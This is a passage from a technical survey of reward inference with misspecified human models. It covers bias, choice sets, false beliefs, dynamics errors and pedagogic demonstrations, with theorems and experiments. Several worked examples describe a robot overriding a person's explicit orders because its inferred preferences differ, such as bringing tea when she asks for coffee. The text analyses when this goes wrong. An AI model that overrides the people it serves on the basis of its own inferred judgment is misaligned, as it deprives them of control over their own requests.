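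How far can a model of the person's errors be wrong before this happens? Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition. They treat a behavioural model as a function *f* that turns a reward function into behaviour. The person really behaves according to another function, *g*. A robot with unlimited data sees the behaviour g(R*) that her true reward R* produces, and settles on some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate accept the result if R̂ and R* are equivalent, for instance because they rank every possible policy in the same order. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.) The model is robust to the misspecification if four things hold:

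- when *f* is correct, it identifies the reward up to equivalence;
- *f* and *g* are different;
- *g* never produces behaviour that *f* rules out;
- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

Their lemma is that if *f* satisfies the first requirement, it is robust to *g* exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation *t* that turns every reward into an equivalent one and makes f(t(R)) differ from f(R) for at least one reward. In other words, a wrong model does no harm when the real person behaves as the modelled person would with an equivalent reward.

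They also prove that three kinds of change to the rewards, alone or in combination, preserve the ranking of policies, and that no others do. The first multiplies all rewards by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it, adjusted for discounting, on leaving. The third moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. A wrong but positive β amounts to multiplying the reward by a positive number, so it preserves the ranking even in tasks with many steps. Impatience changes the ranking in the example above by making the person behave as if A were worth more than B.

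The condition doesn't measure how much damage a misspecification does when it fails the test. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured this with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They started with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value. They then altered one part of it at a time to simulate people who choose noisily, look only a few steps ahead, discount too steeply, fear losses more than they value gains, care only about the most intense moment, or are wrong about what their actions will lead to.

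In one set of tests, Chan and colleagues used 20 randomly generated tasks with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched a person take up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs about the reward function by Bayes' rule. They scored it by log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. A robot that considers all 64 equally likely has a log loss of about 4.2. When the robot treated a biased person as noisily rational, its log loss could be worse than if it had kept its prior beliefs.

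A short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. She misleads the robot much as the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts did. With each step she takes, the robot becomes more certain that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her than the small one.

Chan and colleagues found more encouraging results for models that are only roughly right. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality, even if it got the strength of the bias wrong. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

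They also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the robot knows her bias. In a simulated merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four possible reward functions, so the robot learned almost nothing about which was hers. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Her behaviour was about as informative as narrowing the four possibilities to two. Inference has the most to offer over obedience in cases like this, where a person's behaviour is a poor thing to copy but good evidence of what she wants.

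None of these tests includes an obedient robot. A robot that keeps its prior ignores the person's orders, so doing worse than that robot doesn't mean doing worse than an obedient one. A short-sighted person gives short-sighted orders, and an obedient robot would do worse because it carries out all of them. Log loss also penalizes confident errors heavily, whether or not they change what the robot does.

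### Slightly wrong models

The models in those tests were often badly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a model that is only slightly wrong can still lead a maximum-likelihood robot to infer a very wrong reward. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model gives the person's actions their true probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. They measure the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true weights.

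Their negative theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of observations and any ε above zero. It states that there is always a person who fits the following description. Each observed action is the one she was most likely to take. Her behaviour differs from the model by less than ε in every state and under every reward function. Yet the squared error in her inferred weights is more than half the largest squared distance between any two sets of weights the robot considers. So if the weights have no limit, neither does the error. (The constant seems too high. If a single weight lies between 0 and 1 and the robot infers 0.5, the squared error can't exceed a quarter. The argument still works with a quarter in place of a half.)

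The proof relies on a very odd person, who puts extra probability on tiny intervals around exactly the actions the robot observes, and only when her reward is the one that will mislead it. The intervals are so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. Her probability density is highest at the observed actions, but she would almost never act within those intervals. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

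Their positive theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred weights, π* and π̃ are the person's true and assumed behaviour under the true weights, and the average on the right is over the states she visits. The theorem requires the log-probability of every action, as a function of the weights, to curve downwards by at least some constant *c*. Hong and colleagues assume this of both the person and the model. With unlimited data, a short argument needs it only for the model:

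1. The inferred weights maximise the average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at the true weights is lower by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two.
2. That drop is also equal to the model's divergence from the person at the true weights minus its divergence at the inferred weights.
3. Divergence is never negative, so the drop is at most the divergence at the true weights. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

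The curvature condition fails if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The bound guarantees that the inferred reward becomes accurate as the model does, but it can be far too loose to be useful at any particular level of error. For a person who discounts the future too steeply, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

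$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* the assumed and actual discount factors. Their grid tasks have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98. If the person's own factor were 0.9, the formula would allow a divergence of 1,200. The weight in those tasks lies between 1 and 4, so its squared error can't be more than 9 in any case.

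The experiments are therefore the better evidence about moderate errors. On three grids of 8 by 4 squares, the robot inferred how much a distant goal was worth to a simulated person, who could also stop at a nearer reward worth 1. In the video game *Lunar Lander*, it inferred where the player was trying to land. Hong and colleagues gave the simulated people false beliefs about the physics, excessive impatience or incomplete training. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the robot's model of the person.

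The researchers then collected *Lunar Lander* games from 10 people and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model of the player from a near-optimal one to the imitation of the real ones, the robot inferred the landing site more and more accurately. That is reassuring, but the robot had only one number to infer, and the researchers moved its model in a straight line toward the true one, which a designer could do only if they already knew the true model.

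These results all concern the error in the inferred reward, which is a poor measure of the harm done. For example, a robot that assumes half the true β infers weights twice as large as the true ones. The squared error then equals the squared length of the true weights, but a maximum-likelihood robot still acts exactly as it should.

In the order-giving game, a small error in the reward limits the harm. If the robot picks the wrong action, its own weights must rate that action at least as highly as the truly best one, so the loss comes entirely from the difference between its weights and the true ones. The loss is at most the distance between the two sets of weights multiplied by the distance between the feature lists of the two actions. If this is always less than the person's average loss from her own mistakes, the robot still does better than it would by obeying her. A careful person loses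 little, so the robot needs a more accurate reward to improve on obedience. The limit no longer holds when the robot uses its inferred reward in a new environment because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments amplify even small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one.

A person who is still learning what she likes makes fewer errors over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person whose average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks to zero. They prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of such a person's whole reward function. She eventually gives up bad options almost entirely, so her choices needn't reveal how bad those options were. A noisily rational person still chooses bad options now and then, and how often she chooses them shows how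 much worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a robot can recover her reward function up to a constant, even while she is still learning.

A robot can still discover which action is best from the learner who gives up bad options, without sophisticated inference. When the same choice comes up every round, the robot can obey her with a one-round delay by repeating whatever she did last time. If no single choice can lose more than one unit, the robot's total loss exceeds hers by at most one unit. The robot can therefore do about as well as she does while assuming little about her mistakes, though the result doesn't rule out that a cleverer robot could do better.

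### What behaviour can't reveal

A robot could try to learn both the person's preferences and her biases from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observation alone can't separate the two. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume the robot knows that policy perfectly.

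Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. So her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Likewise, for every planner and every policy it can produce, some reward function leads it to that policy.

The robot can't solve this problem just by preferring simple explanations, according to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann state informally. Suppose a pair (p, R) is reasonable, meaning that it matches human judgement about what the person wants and where she is irrational. Some degenerate pairs that are also compatible with her behaviour are simpler, and another compatible pair is about as complex but has the opposite reward, −R. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. This length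 depends on the programming language, and they acknowledge that the theorem is false in some contrived languages. It holds for "reasonable" languages, but nobody has defined precisely which ones those are.

They describe three degenerate pairings of a person's desires with her degree of rationality. In the first, she wants nothing and follows her policy regardless. In the second, she is perfectly rational and her only desire is to do what she does. In the third, she has the opposite desire and is perfectly irrational in pursuing it. A robot that believed she was perfectly rational would copy her choices, which comes close to literal compliance. A robot that believed she was perfectly irrational would do anything except what she would do.

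The noisily rational model has the same ambiguity on a small scale. Orders reveal only the product βθ, and reversing the signs of both β and θ leaves the product unchanged. A person with a negative β, who favours worse actions, would give the same orders as a normal person with opposite preferences. Orders can't distinguish these two people, so the designer has to assume that β is positive. Milli and colleagues' theorem covers mistakes about the size of β but not its sign.

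These results don't favour obedience. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. This is because a policy's losses under *R* and −*R* add up to the whole gap between the best and worst outcomes, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. An obedient robot follows a policy too, so the result also applies to it. Its designer has to assume that people's orders tend to be good for them, just as the designer of a robot that overrides orders has to assume something about which orders are mistakes.

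Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because nobody can deduce them from observation. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

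## When the robot misjudges the person's options or how the world works

If a person orders a taxi during a train strike, her order shows little about whether she prefers taxis to trains. To learn from a choice, a robot has to know what else the person could have chosen and what she expected each option to lead to. Both enter the formula for the noisily rational person, because the sum in the denominator runs over her options and the value of each option depends on its consequences. A robot that knows every feature she cares about, and how impatient or careless she is, can still misread her if it is wrong about her options or what she expected them to lead to.

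### Options the person didn't have

Freedman and colleagues call the set of things a person could have done her choice set. If the robot assumes the choice set $C_R$, it updates its beliefs after seeing her choose *c* by

$$P(\theta \mid c) \propto P(\theta)\,\frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C_R} e^{\beta R_\theta(c')}}$$

An option that she never had still counts in the sum, as though she had turned it down.

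In the example of the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts, suppose (with made-up numbers) that the robot thinks she is either thrifty and values the cheap packet two units more than the flashy one, or likes flashy packaging and values the flashy packet two units more. With β = 1, a thrifty shopper who saw both would buy the flashy packet 12% of the time, and one who likes flashy packaging would buy it 88% of the time. Each purchase of the flashy packet therefore multiplies the robot's odds that she likes flashy packaging by about 7.4. But if she noticed only the flashy packet, she would have bought it whatever her tastes, so the robot should have learned nothing about them.

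Suppose this happens twice, and then she notices two cereals and orders the plain one. The robot still puts the odds at 7.4 to 1 in favour of flashy packaging, so it overrides her and costs her two units. An obedient robot would have brought the plain cereal. It wouldn't have saved her any money on the peanuts, though, because she would have ordered the packet she noticed. (Freedman and colleagues don't include an obedient robot, so this comparison goes beyond their paper.)

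If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the robot can tell that its list is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues propose that it revert to a safe baseline policy. They study the cases where her choice is on both her own list and the robot's, and divide them into five classes. The letter in each class's name shows whether the best option on either list was available to her, and the number shows how the lists differ.

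| Class | The robot's list | Could she have chosen the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | leaves out some of her options | yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | includes options she didn't have | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | includes options she didn't have | no | 0.23 |
| B3 | does both | no | 2.06 |

Regret here is how much less true reward the robot earns than it would with the right list, so a negative number means that the mistake helped. The figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids with lava on some squares. A simulated person showed the robot the best path on her list. The robot inferred how much she minded lava and each extra step, then planned its own path. Freedman and colleagues ran six random pairs of lists per class on each grid.

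The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to the robot's performance. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

Extra options do little harm in A2 because the person's choice is better than all of them. The robot thinks that she rejected them, and she would have if they had been available. Freedman and colleagues also prove that regret averages zero if she would make the same choice from her list or the robot's and each pair of lists is as likely as the same pair swapped. This is because swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain. The result doesn't cover a robot whose list is always too short.

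In the worst case, the robot concludes the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes lava but can show the robot only two paths, one crossing five squares of lava and one crossing six. She picks the one with five. The robot doesn't know about the path with six and thinks she could also have shown it paths with one or three, so she appears to have chosen the most lava available. If the weight on lava is either −1 or +1, each equally likely at first, and β = 1, the robot ends up 98% sure that she likes lava. If it had known which paths she could show it, it would have been 73% sure that she dislikes lava.

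Her choice can be the worst on the robot's list only if both faults of B3 are present, so that the list omits whatever she turned down and the better options on it were out of her reach. Adding the six-square path to the list would lower the odds from about 55:1 to about 16:1, but they would still be badly wrong.

Repeating her path would have crossed five squares of lava, but a robot that wrongly believes she likes lava will seek out more of it. Literal compliance would therefore have limited the harm. This conclusion also comes from analysis, since none of the simulations includes a robot that simply repeats what the person showed it.

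The lists in those simulations were random, so Freedman and colleagues also tried an error more typical of people on a fifth grid. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot's list had one extra path, which avoided the lava and didn't end at the goal, and this difference led to a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright, but even her best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes she could have kept the cup level, it infers that she wants to spill coffee.

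If the person is perfectly rational, a robot with too long a list of her options can provably become certain of the wrong reward, while a robot with too short a list at worst learns nothing and keeps its prior. Waiting for her to reveal her options would take too long. For example, if she has two options, β is 5 and the better option is worth one unit more, the chance that she shows the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

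The averages in the table don't settle the disagreement in favour of long lists. A list that only left out options lowered the average by 0.04. A list that only added options raised it by 0.04 when the best option was within the person's reach, and lowered it by 0.23 when it wasn't. Either kind of list avoids B3. The best option is usually out of reach for somebody struggling with a joystick, so a short list looks safer for them.

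Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with 10 students, who steered a robot arm through three tasks designed to be too hard to do well. One robot assumed that the students could have done anything, and it learned to reproduce their flawed demonstrations. Another compared each demonstration only with noisier, simpler or steadier versions of it, and it inferred the true reward more accurately and behaved better. The study had no obedient robot, but one would have acted much like the first robot, so a cautious list of the students' options probably worked better than literal compliance would have.

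### Beliefs the person got wrong

A person can know all her options and still be wrong about where they lead. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model someone who acts sensibly given what she believes about the dynamics, but whose beliefs are false. Their formula for her behaviour extends noisy rationality to tasks with many steps:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

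Here *T* gives the probability of each next state *s′*, and γ discounts later rewards. The usual approach sets *T* to the real dynamics and solves for the reward *R*. Reddy and colleagues instead start by watching the person perform tasks with known rewards, and solve for the *T* that best explains her actions. This *T* represents how she believes the world works. They then keep it fixed and use it to work out what she wants in new tasks.

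The method needs several known tasks because, with only one, it could explain anything she did by assuming she thinks every button leads straight to the target.

In one simulation, a person tried to move around a grid of 49 squares with buttons that didn't do what she thought ("left" might have moved her down, for example). A robot that assumed she knew what the buttons did failed to learn her reward, while one that first learned her beliefs recovered it accurately. A third robot, which tried to learn both at once, did better than chance but much worse than the second. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it.

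Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play *Lunar Lander*. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their play was a slower version of the game. An assistant used this to reinterpret each key press $a^h$. It worked out where the player expected the key to take the craft, then chose the action whose real effect came closest:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(T_{\text{believed}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^h)\,\Vert\,T_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\right)$$

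If the player's beliefs are right, her own action already makes this divergence zero, so the assistant has no reason to change it.

With the assistant, players managed to land significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their *intended* actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their actions rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which wasn't statistically significant.

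Reddy and colleagues don't discuss obedience, but their study in effect compares literal compliance with inference, because the unassisted game executes every key press as given. Inference did better. The assistant's task was easier because the researchers knew where each player was supposed to land when they estimated the players' beliefs, and because most of the players' error concerned one number, the speed of the game.

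An obedient robot does better than one that assumes the person's beliefs are true. Suppose a woman wants coffee and three times orders the tin from the left cupboard, not knowing that somebody has swapped the tins and the left one holds tea. Both robots bring her tea. When she discovers the swap and orders the tin on the right, the obedient robot brings coffee at once. The other robot has counted three choices of tea against one of coffee, so it overrides her and brings tea again. The obedient robot can't prevent the harm her false belief causes, but that harm stops once she learns of the mistake.

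Some kinds of feedback let a robot recover a person's preferences without first identifying her false belief. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), simulated people compare short stretches of a robot's movement. Each person scores a stretch by adding the reward along the way to how valuable she thinks it is to be at the end point. The learner estimates the reward and the end point's value separately, so a false belief about what happens next can affect the estimated value without distorting the estimated reward. One simulated person thought the robot could move through walls and another didn't, yet the learner recovered the same reward function from both.

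Villin and colleagues give a guarantee for milder mistakes. If a reward slightly different from the demonstrator's own would explain her behaviour, then using the learned reward in a new environment adds only her own shortfall to the usual estimation error. The guarantee may not cover someone with scrambled buttons, because there may be no reward close to hers that explains what she does.

### When the robot's own model of the world is wrong

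Suppose a person orders a robot to deliver a parcel along an icy path. To her, an on-time delivery is worth 1 unit, a broken parcel is worth −10, and the slow route is worth 0. She knows that one parcel in a hundred breaks on the icy path, so the path is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The robot thinks one in ten breaks, which would make the path worth 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10.

If the robot already knows her preferences, it treats her order as a mistake and loses 0.89 units. If it is still learning them, it infers from her repeated choice of the ice that she loses less than 9 units when a parcel breaks. It will then take risks she wouldn't want on a path that really does break one parcel in ten. In both cases an obedient robot would have avoided the harm if it could carry out her orders without relying on the faulty model.

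How much can such an error cost? Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, prove a limit for a robot that watches a demonstrator in one environment and acts in another without knowing that they differ. A self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different car is in this position. The robot chooses its actions so that it visits each state as often as the demonstrator did. Compared with a robot that learned from demonstrations in its own environment, it loses at most

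$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;d$$

where R_max is the largest reward or penalty and *d* measures the mismatch. To find *d*, one adds up the differences in the probabilities of the next states for each action in each state, and takes the largest total.

If at most 1% of the probability is in the wrong place, *d* is 0.02. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8 units, and total rewards can range from −10 to 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 198 units out of a range of 200, so the limit guarantees almost nothing.

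Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and give an example to support this. In the demonstrator's world, one action usually leads to a good state but leads to a bad one with probability ε, and a second action always leads to the bad state. She always takes the first action. In the robot's world the first action never fails, so to match how often she ended up in the bad state, the robot has to take the second action with probability ε, which loses γd/(1 − γ). The loss grows in proportion to the mismatch, but with γ = 0.9 it is only a tenth of what the bound allows.

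This robot sees only the states that the demonstrator visited. If it had received and followed her order to take the first action, it would have lost nothing. That comparison isn't in the paper, and a different example could give the opposite result. Viano and colleagues point out that the right actions for a goal can change with the dynamics. A driver used to strong brakes will give the order to brake too late in a car with weak ones.

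The proposed remedy is to train the robot against a simulated opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes over with probability ε accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the robot can always choose the good action. On several grids, the standard method got worse as the mismatch grew, while training with the opponent kept the robot closer to the ideal. When the mismatch was small, this training sometimes did slightly worse than the standard method. The designer also needs a rough idea of the mismatch to set the opponent's strength.

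*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, when the inferred and true rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the robot's transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

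For example, suppose the robot thinks that an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, when the real chances are 51% and 49%. Adding *M* to the reward for X and subtracting *M* from the reward for Y doesn't change the action's expected reward in the robot's model, so the robot can't learn from the person's behaviour whether to make that change. In reality, the change raises the expected reward by 0.02*M*, and *M* can be arbitrarily large.

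This is compatible with Viano and colleagues' result, because their bound grows with the largest reward and so allows enormous losses when *M* is enormous. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers the worst case, and real preferences may seldom involve huge rewards that almost cancel out. They suggest that limiting the rewards a robot considers might avoid the problem, but the designer would have to be sure that the limit didn't exclude the true reward.

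A faulty model can also mislead the robot about the present. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that can't observe part of the state, such as a person's goals or mood, and has to estimate it from past observations. Errors in the model distort that estimate, then the features the learner assigns to each option, and finally the reward it infers from the person's comparisons of those options. The paper's bound on the error in the reward has a part that shrinks as she makes more comparisons and a part, caused by the faulty model, that more comparisons don't remove.

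The theorem guarantees that error in the estimated state won't build up over time only if the effects of past states fade quickly. For any two states and the same action in each, the probabilities of what happens next must overlap by a certain amount, which approaches 75% when the learner's observations distinguish the states well. A cup that stays where somebody put it violates this condition, because starting with the cup on the left leads to a different future than starting with it on the right. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a household robot could still do well without it, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

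## Reading behaviour literally and carrying out orders literally

The formula for the noisily rational person assumes she acts only to get the task done. If she knows a robot is learning from her, she may act partly to teach it. A robot can misread her if it doesn't allow for this, or if it expects her to be teaching when she is only doing the task.

Researchers call a robot literal if it assumes that the person isn't teaching it. Such a robot still infers the person's preferences from her behaviour and acts on them, whereas a robot that carries out orders literally infers nothing. The maximum-likelihood and posterior-mean robots both interpret orders literally, and both disobey. The robot that heard five orders for A and then one for B treated all six as an error-prone person's attempts to get what she wanted, so it refused the last one.

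### Actions meant to teach

Suppose a woman carries coffee past a laptop while a robot watches. If she only wants to keep the laptop dry, she passes 30 centimetres from it. If she also wants the robot to notice, she may swing a metre out of her way, because the robot could mistake a smaller detour for an accident. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of showing a child how to tie shoes, which people do slowly, with exaggerated movements and repeated steps. An observer who knows this is a demonstration can use the exaggerations to work out which steps matter.

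The same expectation misleads the robot if the woman isn't teaching. The robot expects anyone who cares about the laptop to keep a metre away, so when she passes at 30 centimetres, it concludes that she doesn't care.

Milli and Dragan (2019) give a simple example in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, in which a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and wants to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just walking is equally likely to take either. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out considering both possibilities equally likely, then sees her on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is just walking, becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. But a person who was teaching the robot would have walked on the grass if she could, to show that it was allowed. A robot that expects teaching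 becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if she was just walking.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2016, model less thorough teachers as well. Their teacher chooses a demonstration *d* according to how strongly it would make a literal observer believe in the true reward function *R*:

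$$P_{\text{show}}(d \mid R) \propto P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The larger α is, the harder she tries to be informative. With α = 1, she walks on allowed grass three times out of four. If a robot expects this and sees her on the pavement, it becomes 80% sure that the grass is forbidden.

People act differently when they are showing someone a goal than when they are only trying to reach it. Ho and colleagues had 59 people move around a grid with three possible goals. Some had to collect the reward, and others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, one route made it clearer than the others where the person was heading. On average, people who were showing a partner took that route in 1.82 of every three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who were just collecting the reward. The showing group took the clearer route more often even though reaching the goal would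 have revealed it anyway.

### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't, or to fail to recognise that they are. They model learning as a common-payoff game, in which the person and the robot receive the same payoff. This payoff can be either the reward the robot later earns or the accuracy of its inference.

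The game has two kinds of person and two kinds of robot. The literal person H₀ acts only for the task, and the literal robot R₀ is the best possible response to her. The pedagogic person H₁ adapts her behaviour to teach R₀, and the pedagogic robot R₁ is the best possible response to *her*. Writing $u_{ij}$ for the payoff when person Hᵢ is paired with robot Rⱼ, Milli and Dragan prove that in every such game

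$$u_{11} \ge u_{10} \ge u_{00} \ge u_{01}$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so no other robot, including R₀, does better with her.
2. H₁ adapts to R₀ in a way that does at least as well as H₀ did with it.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

The theorem holds as long as the person's attempts to teach the literal robot don't make things worse, even if she isn't a good teacher. The literal robot is wrong about a pedagogic person, but it tends to get better evidence than it expects because she has chosen her behaviour to suit it. When a pedagogic robot is paired with a literal person, the evidence is worse than the robot expects.

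In the grass example, suppose the robot later makes its own trip. Crossing the grass earns 3 units if it is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden, while taking the pavement earns nothing. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still assigns a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed. That is enough to make crossing worthwhile, so it crosses whichever route she took. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it has seen her on the grass.

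| Person | Robot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1.50 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1.00 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.00 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.75 |

The tie in the middle is consistent with the theorem, which allows any of the four pairs to tie. (Milli and Dragan write that a pedagogic robot with a literal person "always" does worse than the opposite mismatch, but their proof shows only that it never does better.)

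The theorem guarantees that the literal robot's worse result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worse result. This matters most to a designer who has no idea what people will do. A designer who knows what share of people teach can compare averages instead, and the literal robot won't always be the better choice. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people are teaching.

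### The experiment with human data

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on demonstrations from a second experiment by Ho and colleagues. Ho's team recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and excluded two because of missing data. Each person moved across a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, and each step on a dangerous tile lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe and earned two cents per point.

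One group played only for points. The other group also knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus. This second group visited a wider variety of safe colours and often went in loops. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. Looping on safe squares did not lose them any points, and the two groups earned about the same.

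Milli and Dragan gave these demonstrations to a literal robot and a pedagogic one. Both started with all eight reward functions equally likely, watched a demonstration, and guessed the most probable one. The pedagogic robot assumed that the person's reward was the points in the game plus a bonus for every increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. Earlier work had fitted its settings to human demonstrations.

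From the most accurate pairing to the least, the results were:

1. literal robot, pedagogic people
2. pedagogic robot, pedagogic people
3. literal robot, literal people
4. pedagogic robot, literal people

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with literal people than the literal robot was with pedagogic people. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do best when people are teaching, but the literal robot was more accurate with these people. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that literal interpretation is better for learning from teachers. It does show that a robot can correctly expect people to teach without measurably gaining accuracy from it.

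The theorem assumes that the pedagogic robot is the best response to the people teaching it, but the robot in the experiment was the best response to a *model* of those people. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones that followed the model, the pedagogic robot performed best.

They attribute this to some people acting literally when they were supposed to be teaching. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people playing only for points, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When only 70% of the simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

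In another test, the simulated teachers mixed the two kinds of behaviour from one step to the next. When they all chose a pedagogic action half the time, which was the best fit for the group as a whole, the pedagogic robot was 97% accurate. When each teacher used the mixture that best fitted a particular real person, the robot's accuracy fell to 90% again.

Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result, because a ten-point drop would still leave the pedagogic robot ahead of the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more, and nobody knows what those were.

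### Does a better model of teaching help?

Milli and Dragan tried to fix this by giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which described the real teachers much more accurately, but the robot did no better. They argue that a model can be better at predicting what people do and yet worse for inferring what they want.

They prove this with a small example, which has two possible wishes, three possible actions and nine observations. Under the first wish, the person takes action 1 twice and action 2 once. Under the second, she takes action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Only action 2 leaves any doubt about her wish. One model matches these frequencies exactly, and a rival wrongly has her taking action 2 two-thirds of the time under the second wish. The exact model makes the nine actions four times as probable as the rival does. But if the robot begins by treating the wishes as equally likely,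 the exact model gives a probability of 1/8 to the right wishes in all nine cases, and the rival gives 4/27, which is slightly higher. (The paper gives 8/81 for the rival, an arithmetic slip that would reverse the conclusion.)

The example depends on the robot having a wrong prior. The second wish occurs twice as often as the first, and if the robot knew this, the exact model would score 4/27 and the rival only about 0.128. So the example is a warning against judging one part of a robot's model by itself, and doesn't show that accurate models of people are dangerous. Dragan was more hopeful in a later talk, *Optimized Misalignment*. She relied on the same kind of curvature condition as Hong and colleagues to argue that better models of people would probably lead to better learned rewards.

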